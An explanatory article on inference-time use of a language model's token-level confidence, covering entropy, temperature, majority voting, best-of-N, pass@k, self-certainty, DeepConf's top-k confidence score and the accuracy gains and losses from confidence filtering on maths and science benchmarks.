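# Using a language model's own confidence at inference time: selecting reasoning traces and sharpening the output distribution without retraining

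## What does it mean to use a model's confidence without retraining it?

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, and at every step it assigns a probability to each piece that could come next. The model is confident, in a narrow statistical sense, when nearly all of the probability falls on one continuation, and less confident when the probability is spread over many. Researchers have used these probabilities to get better answers from a trained model, mostly on problems in mathematics, science and programming, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The methods are applied at inference time, when the model answers questions. Some sample many answers and use the probabilities to choose among them, while others alter the probabilities so that the model samples from a narrower range.

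### From logits to a trace

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the Qwen2.5 models, which much of this research uses, the vocabulary has roughly 150,000 entries. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the network outputs one raw score, called a logit, for every entry. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

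p(j) = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Here zⱼ is the logit of token j. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The sampling program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. A trace is one complete response, including its reasoning and final answer. Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives different traces on different runs, and some may reach the right answer while others miss it.

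The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole trace y for a prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed in the light of everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A trace of three tokens with probabilities 0.665, 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of about 0.30, the product of the three. Reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens, and even a thousand tokens at 0.9 each give a product of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Practitioners therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them. They often divide the total by the number of tokens, because otherwise a long trace would score badly just for being long.

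Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a next-token distribution it is

H = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j)

With natural logarithms, the three-token distribution above has an entropy of 0.83. If the three tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.10, the highest possible for three options. It would fall to 0.11 if their probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The distribution over whole traces also has an entropy. There are too many possible traces to list, but we can estimate this entropy by sampling some and averaging the negative logarithm of their probabilities.

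Temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, is the simplest control over entropy. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities move to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the entropy drops from 0.83 to 0.44. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. Lowering the temperature makes the leading token come up more often, but it doesn't change how the model ranks the tokens by probability.

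### Voting, best-of-N and pass@k

The standard way to combine several reasoning traces ignores the model's confidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled multiple traces per question and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They called this self-consistency, but it is also known as majority voting. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistaken routes tend to lead to different answers. With 40 traces per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, up from 56.5% with a single greedy trace. Voting works only where a program can tell that two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays or code. It also goes wrong when the model's mistakes lead to the same answer.

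Voting also takes a lot of compute. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 68% with one trace to 82% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but required 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens. Much of the interest in confidence comes from the hope of getting the same gain with less compute.

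Best-of-N samples N traces, scores each one and returns the trace with the highest score, whether or not the others agree with it. The score often comes from a separate model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) samples 100 solutions to each problem and ranks them with a verifier, a network trained on solutions labeled by whether their final answers were correct. A confidence score can replace the verifier's score. It is any number computed from the model's own token probabilities to estimate how sure the model is of a trace, and it requires almost no extra computation because the model already computes those probabilities when it generates the trace.

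To judge such methods one needs to know how good the pool of traces was to begin with. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled trace is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Generate n traces for a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

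pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct trace. With 10 traces of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased. The estimator is sound only if the n traces are independent draws from the model's distribution, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates because some evaluations of coding systems have ignored it.

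Pass@k is also the upper limit for any rule that picks one answer out of k traces, whether by vote or by score, because no such rule can succeed when all k are wrong. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is therefore the most that selection can gain. Chen and colleagues measured how much of this gap a simple confidence score could close. Codex-S, a model that OpenAI had tuned on programming problems, solved 37.7% of 164 test problems with one sample. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token out of 100 raised this to 44.5%. An oracle that ran the unit tests and kept a program that passed would have reached 77.5%, so the confidence score closed about a sixth of the gap. In related tests with Codex-12B, choosing by total log-probability instead of the average could do slightly worse than picking at random.

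### The assumption behind every method

These methods all assume that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, a premise that Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. The premise predates language models and comes from work on classifiers. Researchers there turned it into a training objective called entropy minimization, which makes a model's output distribution more concentrated without using labelled answers.

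*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) describes a way to train a classifier when only some examples have labels. It fits the labelled examples and adds a penalty, with an adjustable weight, on the entropy of the classifier's predictions for the rest. The penalty favours placing the boundary between classes where examples are sparse, which is sensible if the classes form separate clusters. Averaged over 75 artificial set-ups, a logistic regression with the penalty misclassified 14.1% of test examples, against 14.9% without it and 10.4% when the classifier had every label. Unlabelled examples helped mostly where the classes overlapped little. Grandvalet and Bengio also built data in which the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, so confidence was no guide to the correct class. There, cross-validation, which relies on labelled examples,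 set the penalty's weight close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained without the unlabelled data.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapted trained image classifiers to corrupted pictures at test time, without labels. On each incoming batch, it adjusts the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalization layers, under 1% of all parameters, to lower the entropy of the predictions. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs degraded by noise, blur, fog and similar effects, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a baseline that only re-estimated the normalization statistics. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Because Tent changes weights, it is a precursor to the inference-time methods rather than one of them. The entropy of a single prediction can be lowered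 trivially by putting all the probability on the option that already leads. Tent avoids this by adjusting parameters shared across a whole batch of images, but a method that adjusts a single next-token distribution doesn't have that constraint.

It is unclear how far the success of entropy minimization on images supports the premise about confidence. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) removed every image that the classifier had initially got right, where its confidence was justified, and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when all images were included. The paper's explanation is that the procedure pulls the internal representations of test images into tight clusters near those of the training images; after many more steps, the clusters drift away and accuracy falls. *Entropy Minimization without Model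 Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces the worst failures to a bias present before adaptation. On heavily fogged pictures, its classifier labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser" before entropy minimization and 99.3% afterward, when the true share was 0.2%.

Researchers began applying the idea to language models in earnest in 2025. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to give answers that agree in meaning across samples. They place their work in the line from Grandvalet and Bengio through Tent. Agarwal and colleagues tried both training and a version that leaves the weights unchanged. They found that lowering entropy brought no improvement on a task that requires reasoning about an individual person's values. They also found that in mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gained less from training on confidence than the Qwen2.5 models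 did, perhaps because it was less capable to start with.

### Selection and sharpening

The methods that need no retraining fall into two families. The first, selection, leaves the model's distribution unchanged. It samples traces as usual, computes a confidence score for each, and uses the scores to keep, weight or drop traces. The simplest case is best-of-N with a confidence score. Fu and colleagues use confidence filtering, which discards all but the highest-scoring traces before the vote. Their variant saves compute by stopping low-confidence traces before they are finished.

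Sharpening changes the distribution before or during sampling to make likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones less so. Lowering the temperature is the familiar example. Agarwal and colleagues instead run a small optimization on the logits at each step until the entropy is low enough. A more ambitious target is the power distribution, which raises the probability of every whole trace to a power above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1.

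Each family makes a different assumption about confidence. Selection needs correct traces to score higher than incorrect traces for the same question. A model's confidence could track its accuracy across questions, high on easy ones and low on hard ones, without separating correct from incorrect attempts at any one question. Wang and colleagues found a version of this problem when they weighted each of PaLM-540B's votes by the trace's length-normalised probability. Weighted voting scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the 74.4% of the plain vote, because the normalised probabilities of the different traces were nearly equal.

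Sharpening helps only when the model already favors correct outputs. If a question has only two possible traces, a correct one with probability 0.4 and a wrong one with probability 0.6, squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the correct trace's probability to 0.31. A majority vote over many samples also fails on this question.

The families also conflict, because sharpening makes traces more alike and selection depends on their being different. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

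### The trained alternative

Researchers usually compare these methods with reinforcement learning on checked answers, which does change the weights. The model attempts each training question several times, a program checks each final answer against the known one (or runs the code against tests), and the update makes rewarded traces more probable. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the reward is a fixed amount for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. Two common algorithms are GRPO and RLOO. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the difference between each trace's reward and the average for all traces of the same question, then divides it by the standard deviation of those rewards. RLOO, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied to language models, compares each trace's reward with the average for the other traces of that question.

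*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that such training raised one model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Adding majority voting raised the score to 86.7%.

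## How is a trace's confidence computed from token probabilities?

A language model produces a next-token distribution for each of the n tokens in a trace. To compute a confidence score, researchers reduce each distribution to a number and then combine the n numbers into one. They have done both steps in different ways, and two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of traces in opposite orders.

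### Log-probability, perplexity and length

The simplest scores use only the probability of the token that the program drew. The mean log-probability of a trace y for a prompt x is

(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with t running from 1 to n. It is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean more confidence. Perplexity is the exponential of its negative. Low perplexity means high confidence, and the two scores always rank traces identically. For a trace of three tokens with probabilities 0.665, 0.9 and 0.5, the mean log-probability is −0.40 and the perplexity is about 1.5. The exponential of the mean log-probability itself is 0.67, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. As *MARS* (2024) notes, this quantity is not a true probability of the trace, although some methods use it as a stand-in for one.

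Dividing by n can change which trace scores higher. Suppose one trace has 1,000 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.10, and another has 2,000 tokens with a mean of −0.08. The longer trace has the higher mean, but the totals are −100 and −160, so the shorter trace is e⁶⁰ times as probable. *Language Model Cascades* (2024), which studies when a small model should pass a query to a larger one, suggests that totals are also less reliable for longer traces, because each token's probability is an imperfect estimate and the errors compound. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) weighted votes by the probability of the whole trace and found no systematic gain over counting every vote equally.

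Length normalisation usually helps. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) compared scores with and without it on translation and speech recognition, and the normalised scores did better except in one case, where the models were largely copying their input. A single failed copy was the warning sign there, and longer sentences had more chances to contain one, but averaging over tokens diluted it.

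The mean is also biased. According to *Language Model Cascades*, it can over-correct for length and make short outputs seem more uncertain. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares the scores that models give to paired sentences, and reports that dividing by length replaces the preference for short sentences with a bias that depends on how the tokenizer splits words. "Himself", for instance, takes two tokens where the other reflexive pronouns take one. Splitting matters because the first piece of a word largely determines the rest. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the average entropy of two-piece words in Qwen3-8B was 0.35 at the first piece and 0.03 at the second. Splitting a word in two can therefore raise the mean even if the model is no surer of the word.

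One compromise is to divide the total by a quantity that grows more slowly than n. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) divides by ((5 + n)/6)^0.6, a formula from earlier work by other researchers. This turns the totals of −100 and −160 above into −4.63 and −4.89, so the shorter trace still scores higher, but only slightly.

### Entropy and self-certainty

The log-probability of a drawn token depends partly on the luck of the draw. If the model gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1, the step scores −0.11 or −2.30 depending on which one comes up, although the model's uncertainty was the same. Scores based on the whole distribution don't have this problem. The most familiar is mean token entropy,

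(1/n) Σₜ Hₜ

where Hₜ is the entropy of the distribution at step t. Low values mean confidence, so anyone using it to pick the most confident trace reverses the sign.

Over a long trace, entropy and log-probability tend to give similar measures of confidence. The expected log-probability of a token drawn from a distribution equals minus the distribution's entropy, and the random differences between the two mostly average out over thousands of steps. The scores differ more when the program samples at a temperature below 1 but computes them from the original probabilities, because it then draws likely tokens more often than those probabilities would predict.

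Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed measuring how far each distribution lies from a uniform one, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions. Averaged over the trace, it gives

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V × pₜ(j))

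where V is the size of the vocabulary and pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at step t. The score is zero if every distribution is uniform, and it has no upper limit. Leaving out the V inside the logarithm gives a cross-entropy version, which is larger by the constant log V and ranks traces the same way. For a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the cross-entropy version is 1.41 and self-certainty is 0.31.

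Self-certainty and entropy differ in the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The divergence from the model's distribution to the uniform one is log V − H, or negative entropy plus a constant. It weights each token by its probability, so the result depends mostly on the likely tokens. Kang and colleagues measure from the uniform distribution to the model's, which gives every token the same weight, 1/V. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the most likely token gets 1/150,000 of the weight, and nearly all of the score comes from tokens the model would almost never sample.

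When one token has most of the probability, the cross-entropy version of self-certainty is roughly the difference between the highest logit and the mean logit. Under the softmax, −log p(j) equals log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − zⱼ, where zⱼ is the logit of token j. The score averages this over the vocabulary, which gives log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) minus the mean logit, and the first term is close to the highest logit when one token has most of the probability.

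### The top-k score

DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses only the k most probable tokens at each step:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log p(j), with j running over the top k tokens

They call this token confidence, and their code uses k = 20. Using only the top k tokens is practical because the programs that run language models commonly return log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens.

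A high score indicates confidence, even though the score rises as the candidate tokens become less probable. The probabilities sum to 1, so when the leading token has nearly all of the probability, the other candidates have very little. Their logarithms are large and negative, and the minus sign in the formula makes them large and positive, which raises the score.

With k = 3, if the top three probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005, their negative logarithms are 0.02, 4.61 and 5.30, which average to a score of 3.31. The leading token contributes almost nothing to that score. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.92, 1.20 and 1.61, and the score is only 1.24. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) likewise describes the score as a measure of how peaked the distribution is, as opposed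 to how unlikely the drawn token was. Fu and colleagues' code leaves out the separate entry for the drawn token and averages over the list of candidates, so a step gets the same score whichever token the program draws.

The score's weakness is its dependence on very unlikely tokens, as the third and fourth rows of this table show. The table also gives the sum of squared probabilities, a measure based on Gini impurity that Kang and colleagues tried. In the first two rows, a fourth token has all the remaining probability.

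| Probabilities | Log-probability of leading token | Entropy | Sum of squares | Top-k score (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.961 | 3.31 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.92 | 1.28 | 0.300 | 1.24 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.815 | 2.03 |
| 0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001 | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.820 | 3.87 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.001 each | −6.91 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

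The third and fourth distributions both give the leading token a probability of 0.90, and their entropies differ only slightly, but their top-k scores are 2.03 and 3.87. Almost all of the difference comes from the third candidate, which has a probability of 0.05 in the third distribution and 0.0001 in the fourth. The fourth distribution even scores higher than the first, whose leading token has a probability of 0.98. Making any one candidate ten times less likely adds log(10)/k to the score, however unlikely that candidate already was. This is 0.77 for k = 3 and 0.12 for k = 20, so a larger k reduces the effect of any single token.

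The last row shows that the top-k score can rise as the model's predictions become less certain. The score is lowest, at log k, when k tokens share all the probability equally, and it rises again if the probability spreads beyond those k tokens. Self-certainty over the full vocabulary doesn't have this flaw, because a uniform distribution always gets the lowest score. Trained models rarely produce distributions anywhere near that flat, so the flaw may matter little in practice, but the two scores are still different quantities. However, Fu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use the name self-certainty for the trace average of the top-k score.

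Scores also can't be compared directly across models, so each model needs its own cutoff. With k = 20, Zhou and colleagues found that the average score on word-like tokens ranged from 7.8 for GPT-OSS-20B to 13.7 for Gemma 4-26B. Qwen3-8B averaged 13.0, which corresponds to a geometric mean of about two in a million for the 20 probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler related score, the logit gap, which is the highest logit minus the twentieth highest and requires no softmax. Dividing all the logits by a temperature divides every gap by the same number, so the ranking of a fixed set of traces stays the same. Using a logit of a different rank in place of the twentieth made little difference to how well the gap predicted correctness, at least for ranks beyond about the tenth.

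### Why Kang and colleagues preferred self-certainty

Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with perplexity, entropy, the sum of squared probabilities, and the exponential of the entropy. They sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LiveBench-Math, a set of problems released after the model, and used each score to pick one response from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64.

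They chose self-certainty mainly because its performance kept improving as the number of candidates grew. The other scores levelled off or got worse after 16 candidates. This is a serious defect in a score for best-of-N, because each additional candidate is another chance for a wrong trace to get an unusually high score.

Another reason to prefer self-certainty was that every other score tended to be higher for longer responses, even though all the scores were averages over tokens. This bias is the opposite of the one in summed log-probabilities, and it would reward a model for padding its reasoning.

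Kang and colleagues also looked at responses that never reached a usable answer, using 64 samples for each Level 4 problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. These responses often repeated themselves, stopped early or rambled without following the instructions. Their perplexity tended to indicate high confidence, but their self-certainty was low. High confidence makes sense for repetition, because a model that has begun to repeat itself can easily predict its next token. Kang and colleagues don't fully explain why the two scores differ here, and the result comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

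They tried replacing the uniform distribution in the formula with the token frequencies in the model's own answers to MATH training questions. This made almost no difference on the MATH test set but lowered the GSM8K score by about two points with 64 candidates. They kept the uniform distribution because it doesn't have to be estimated from any particular set of problems.

A later comparison by Zhou and colleagues only partly supports the choice. The top-k score separated correct from incorrect traces better than entropy did on both Qwen3 models and the larger of two Gemma 4 models, but there was little difference between the two measures on the smaller Gemma model.

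### From token scores to a trace score

Kang and colleagues average self-certainty over the whole trace. They acknowledge that reward models, which are separate networks trained to grade answers, usually take the lowest score of any step, on the view that one bad step spoils a solution. They defend the mean by arguing that an early mistake also lowers the model's confidence in later steps. In their example, a trace that factors a quadratic equation wrongly also gets lower self-certainty on its later steps, even though the arithmetic in those steps is correct. The perplexity of the later steps was about the same whether or not the earlier ones were right.

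Fu and colleagues argue that the mean hides too much. A trace may break down for a few hundred tokens and then carry on fluently, and the confident stretches will cover for the bad one. They suggest several alternatives, all built on the top-k score:

- *Group confidence* is the average over a sliding window, typically the latest 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. It smooths out the jumps between neighbouring tokens and gives a running value at each point in the trace.
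- *Bottom 10% group confidence* is the mean of the lowest tenth of these window averages. Fu and colleagues designed it to catch stretches where confidence drops sharply, which they associate with repeated words such as "wait" and "however".
- *Lowest group confidence* is the single lowest window average. A program can track it while the trace is still being written, which makes early stopping possible.
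- *Tail confidence* is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens. Its purpose is to catch traces that start well and go wrong near the end, where the model settles on its answer.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Trace A has 10,000 tokens, each with a confidence of 15, except for a run of 1,000 in the middle at 8. Trace B has a confidence of 14 at every token.

| Rule (2,048-token windows) | Trace A | Trace B |
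|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace mean | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Bottom 10% of groups | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Lowest group | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Tail | 15.0 | 14.0 |

Trace A scores higher on the mean and tail rules, despite its sharp drop in confidence midway, while trace B scores higher on the two group rules. The group rules give the same result here because the windows overlap, and more than a thousand of them contain the entire weak stretch. If that stretch came at the very end, only the final window would contain all of it, so the bottom-10% score would be higher than the lowest-group score. The scores also depend on window length. With 1,024-token windows, trace A's lowest-group score would fall to 8.2.

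The argument against the mean is stronger for some token scores than for others. Doubtful tokens already dominate the mean log-probability. A log-probability can't exceed zero, and a token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the summed negative log-probability, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. This may be why *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), which scores a trace using only its least probable tokens, produces rankings that correlate at 0.983 with those from the ordinary mean log-probability. The top-k score, by contrast, is large for near-certain tokens, and these can outweigh a stretch of low-confidence tokens.

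Even for the top-k score, the choice of rule had a modest effect on average accuracy. Fu and colleagues tested the rules on 23 combinations of model and benchmark, keeping the top 10% of traces before the vote. Average accuracy differed by less than 0.6 points among the four rules in the table. A score from the first 10% of each trace did worse than all four.

The window also has to suit the length of the traces. If a trace is shorter than 2,048 tokens, a 2,048-token tail covers the whole trace, so tail confidence is the same as mean confidence. Li and colleagues cut the window to 64 tokens when they applied DeepConf to problems with short solutions.

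Liu and colleagues object that all such rules fix in advance where the useful information lies. They trained a small neural network on the full sequence of top-k scores, up to the last 2,048, without giving it the question or the text. The network distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones better than tail confidence did at every length they tried. But training it required traces already marked right or wrong, 128 for each of 600 training questions per benchmark, whereas the fixed rules need no labelled answers.

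## Does choosing traces by confidence beat a plain majority vote?

Confidence scores can be used to pick a single trace, weight the votes, or discard low-confidence traces before a vote. In most published tests, the single most confident trace is right less often than a plain majority vote, and weighted votes do about as well as plain ones. Discarding traces improves accuracy slightly on average, but most of the gain comes from one model, and accuracy falls on some tests.

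### Picking the most confident trace

Kang and colleagues also compared best-of-N by self-certainty with voting, again using up to 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded responses without a usable answer. Their benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, LiveBench-Math and CRUXEval-O, a test of predicting the output of Python programs. Their baseline was the first usable answer, which is close to what a single trace would give.

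Averaged over the four benchmarks, with a small and a large N for each, the first usable answer was correct 47.94% of the time, the most self-certain trace 52.71% and the majority answer 56.15%. Self-certainty therefore carries some information about correctness, but agreement among the traces carries more. The MATH results cover a wider set of rules:

| Rule | Accuracy with 8 traces (%) | Accuracy with 64 traces (%) |
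|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.08 | 49.09 |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.92 | 32.94 |
| Most self-certain trace | 54.63 | 56.70 |
| Majority vote | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| Answer with the highest total self-certainty | 59.06 | 63.51 |
| Borda vote, p = 0.3 | 59.04 | 63.60 |
| Borda vote, p = 1.2 | 58.86 | 64.10 |

Choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty does worst, and with 64 traces it does far worse than a single trace. This is probably because an answer given by only one trace can win with one unusually high score, while the average for a common answer stays near the typical level. More traces bring more one-off wrong answers, so the method gets worse as N grows. Best-of-N suffers less from this because an answer with many traces has more chances to hold the top score.

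Best-of-N is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where it is hard to match answers for a vote. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, Kang and colleagues found that choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that accuracy rose with N. Choosing by self-certainty also beat universal self-consistency, which asks the model to read its own samples and choose the most consistent one.

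### Voting by rank

The last two rows of the table come from a compromise that Kang and colleagues based on the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank the candidates. They rank the N traces from most to least self-certain and give the trace at rank r

v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

votes for its answer. With p = 0 every trace has one vote, which is plain majority voting. As p grows, the top-ranked trace outweighs all the others and the rule turns into best-of-N.

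Suppose the two most confident of five traces answer B and the other three answer A. A wins a plain vote by 3 to 2. With p = 1, the traces get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, from most to least confident, so B wins by 9 to 6. With p = 0.3, A wins by 3.62 to 3.14. The exponent p thus sets how large a majority the confidence ranking can overturn.

Across the four benchmarks, Borda voting with exponents of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 averaged between 56.48% and 56.51%, about a third of a point above the plain vote's 56.15%. With an exponent of 2, it fell to 55.67%. On MATH, the best exponent rose from 0.5 with 8 traces to 1.2 with 64. Kang and colleagues recommend either searching for a good value, which requires labelled questions, or using 0.3 for up to 16 traces and 1.2 for 32 or more. They compared exponents on the same benchmarks they report, so the best result for each number of traces slightly overstates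 the gain.

The methods ranked in the same order as before with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for long reasoning. On the Level 3 problems in MATH, with 64 traces, the trace with the highest self-certainty scored 84.08%, the majority vote 87.62%, and Borda voting (p = 1.2) 88.06%. But this was a single run, and the two votes differed by about five problems.

### Weighting and filtering

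DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, combines two operations that have very different effects. Its offline version works on finished traces (an online version stops some of them early):

1. Sample N traces for the question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Compute a confidence score for every trace, such as its tail confidence.
3. Keep the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of the traces and discard the rest.
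4. For each distinct answer, add up the scores of the remaining traces that gave it, and return the answer with the highest total.

Step 3 is confidence filtering and step 4 is confidence-weighted voting. Leaving out step 3 gives a weighted vote over all the traces.

Fu and colleagues tested five open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were four mathematics contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad, or BRUMO, and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, or HMMT) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The two GPT-OSS models have no GPQA results, which leaves 23 pairs of model and benchmark. For each problem, they generated 4,096 traces, drew 512 of them at a time, applied each rule to the draw, and averaged the accuracy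 over 64 draws. Keeping the top 10% of 512 leaves about 51 traces for the vote.

This table gives the average accuracy over the 23 pairs. The plain majority vote averaged 83.0%.

| Score | Weighted vote, all traces (%) | Top 90%, then weighted vote (%) | Top 10%, then weighted vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace mean | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Bottom 10% of groups | 83.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| Lowest group | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
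| Tail (2,048 tokens) | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

Weighting votes by confidence does almost nothing on its own, and nearly all of the improvement comes from discarding the least confident 90% of the traces. For example, suppose six traces answer A, each with a confidence of 15, and five answer B, each with a confidence of 17. A wins the plain vote by six to five and the weighted vote by 90 to 85, because B's traces would need to be more than 1.2 times as confident as A's to make up for being outnumbered. But if only the four most confident traces vote, B wins by four to zero, which helps only if B is right.

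Weighting votes by confidence can overturn a 60–40 majority only if the minority traces are, on average, more than one and a half times as confident as the majority traces. Top-k scores don't usually vary that much. In Fu and colleagues' plot for HMMT 2025, nearly all traces have a mean confidence between roughly 14 and 22, even across 30 different problems.

Adding or subtracting a constant from every score can also change the result of a weighted vote, although it doesn't change the ranking of the traces. If we subtract 12 from every score in the example above, A's traces count 3 each and B's count 5, and B wins by 25 to 18. The two versions of self-certainty differ by a constant, log V, which is about 12 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues used ranks instead partly because summed scores are sensitive to scale. The flat results in the table therefore apply to weights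 proportional to DeepConf's raw score. Weights that rose more steeply with confidence would behave more like a filter, with both its benefits and its risks.

### Where filtering helps and where it hurts

The averages conceal large changes in both directions. This table shows how many percentage points the tail-confidence filter added to or took from the majority vote when it kept the top 10% of 512 traces:

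| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | +6.6 | +5.1 | +0.1 | +14.3 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +6.6 | −6.9 | +0.5 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.1 | +0.1 | −2.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +0.6 | −2.7 | −1.7 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 | −4.0 | – |

DeepConf's selection rule was more accurate than a plain majority vote in 16 of 23 model-benchmark pairs, less accurate in six and equally accurate in one. In its best-known result, the rule raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0% to 99.9%. But it lowered the same model's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%, and Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 82.6% to 75.7%.

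DeepSeek-8B accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain. Without it, the average gain drops from 1.5 points to 0.4 over the other 18 pairs. On those 18 pairs, the lowest-group score improves on plain voting by an average of 0.7 points, while filtering by the whole-trace mean does 0.3 points worse than plain voting. On HMMT 2025, that filter raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 84.3% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3%.

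Fu and colleagues tested the lowest-group score in 20 settings across the four contests, with vote sizes of up to 512. Keeping the top 10% of traces by this score helped in 12 settings, by 0.26 to 9.38 points, and hurt in eight, by 0.31 to 4.69 points. The average change was +1.22 points. They attribute the losses to rare problems where confidence is concentrated on a wrong answer.

The paper suggests keeping the top 90% of traces when stability matters most. In the same 20 settings, this changed accuracy by −0.21 to +0.73 points, with an average of +0.17. It is safe mainly because it leaves most votes unchanged.

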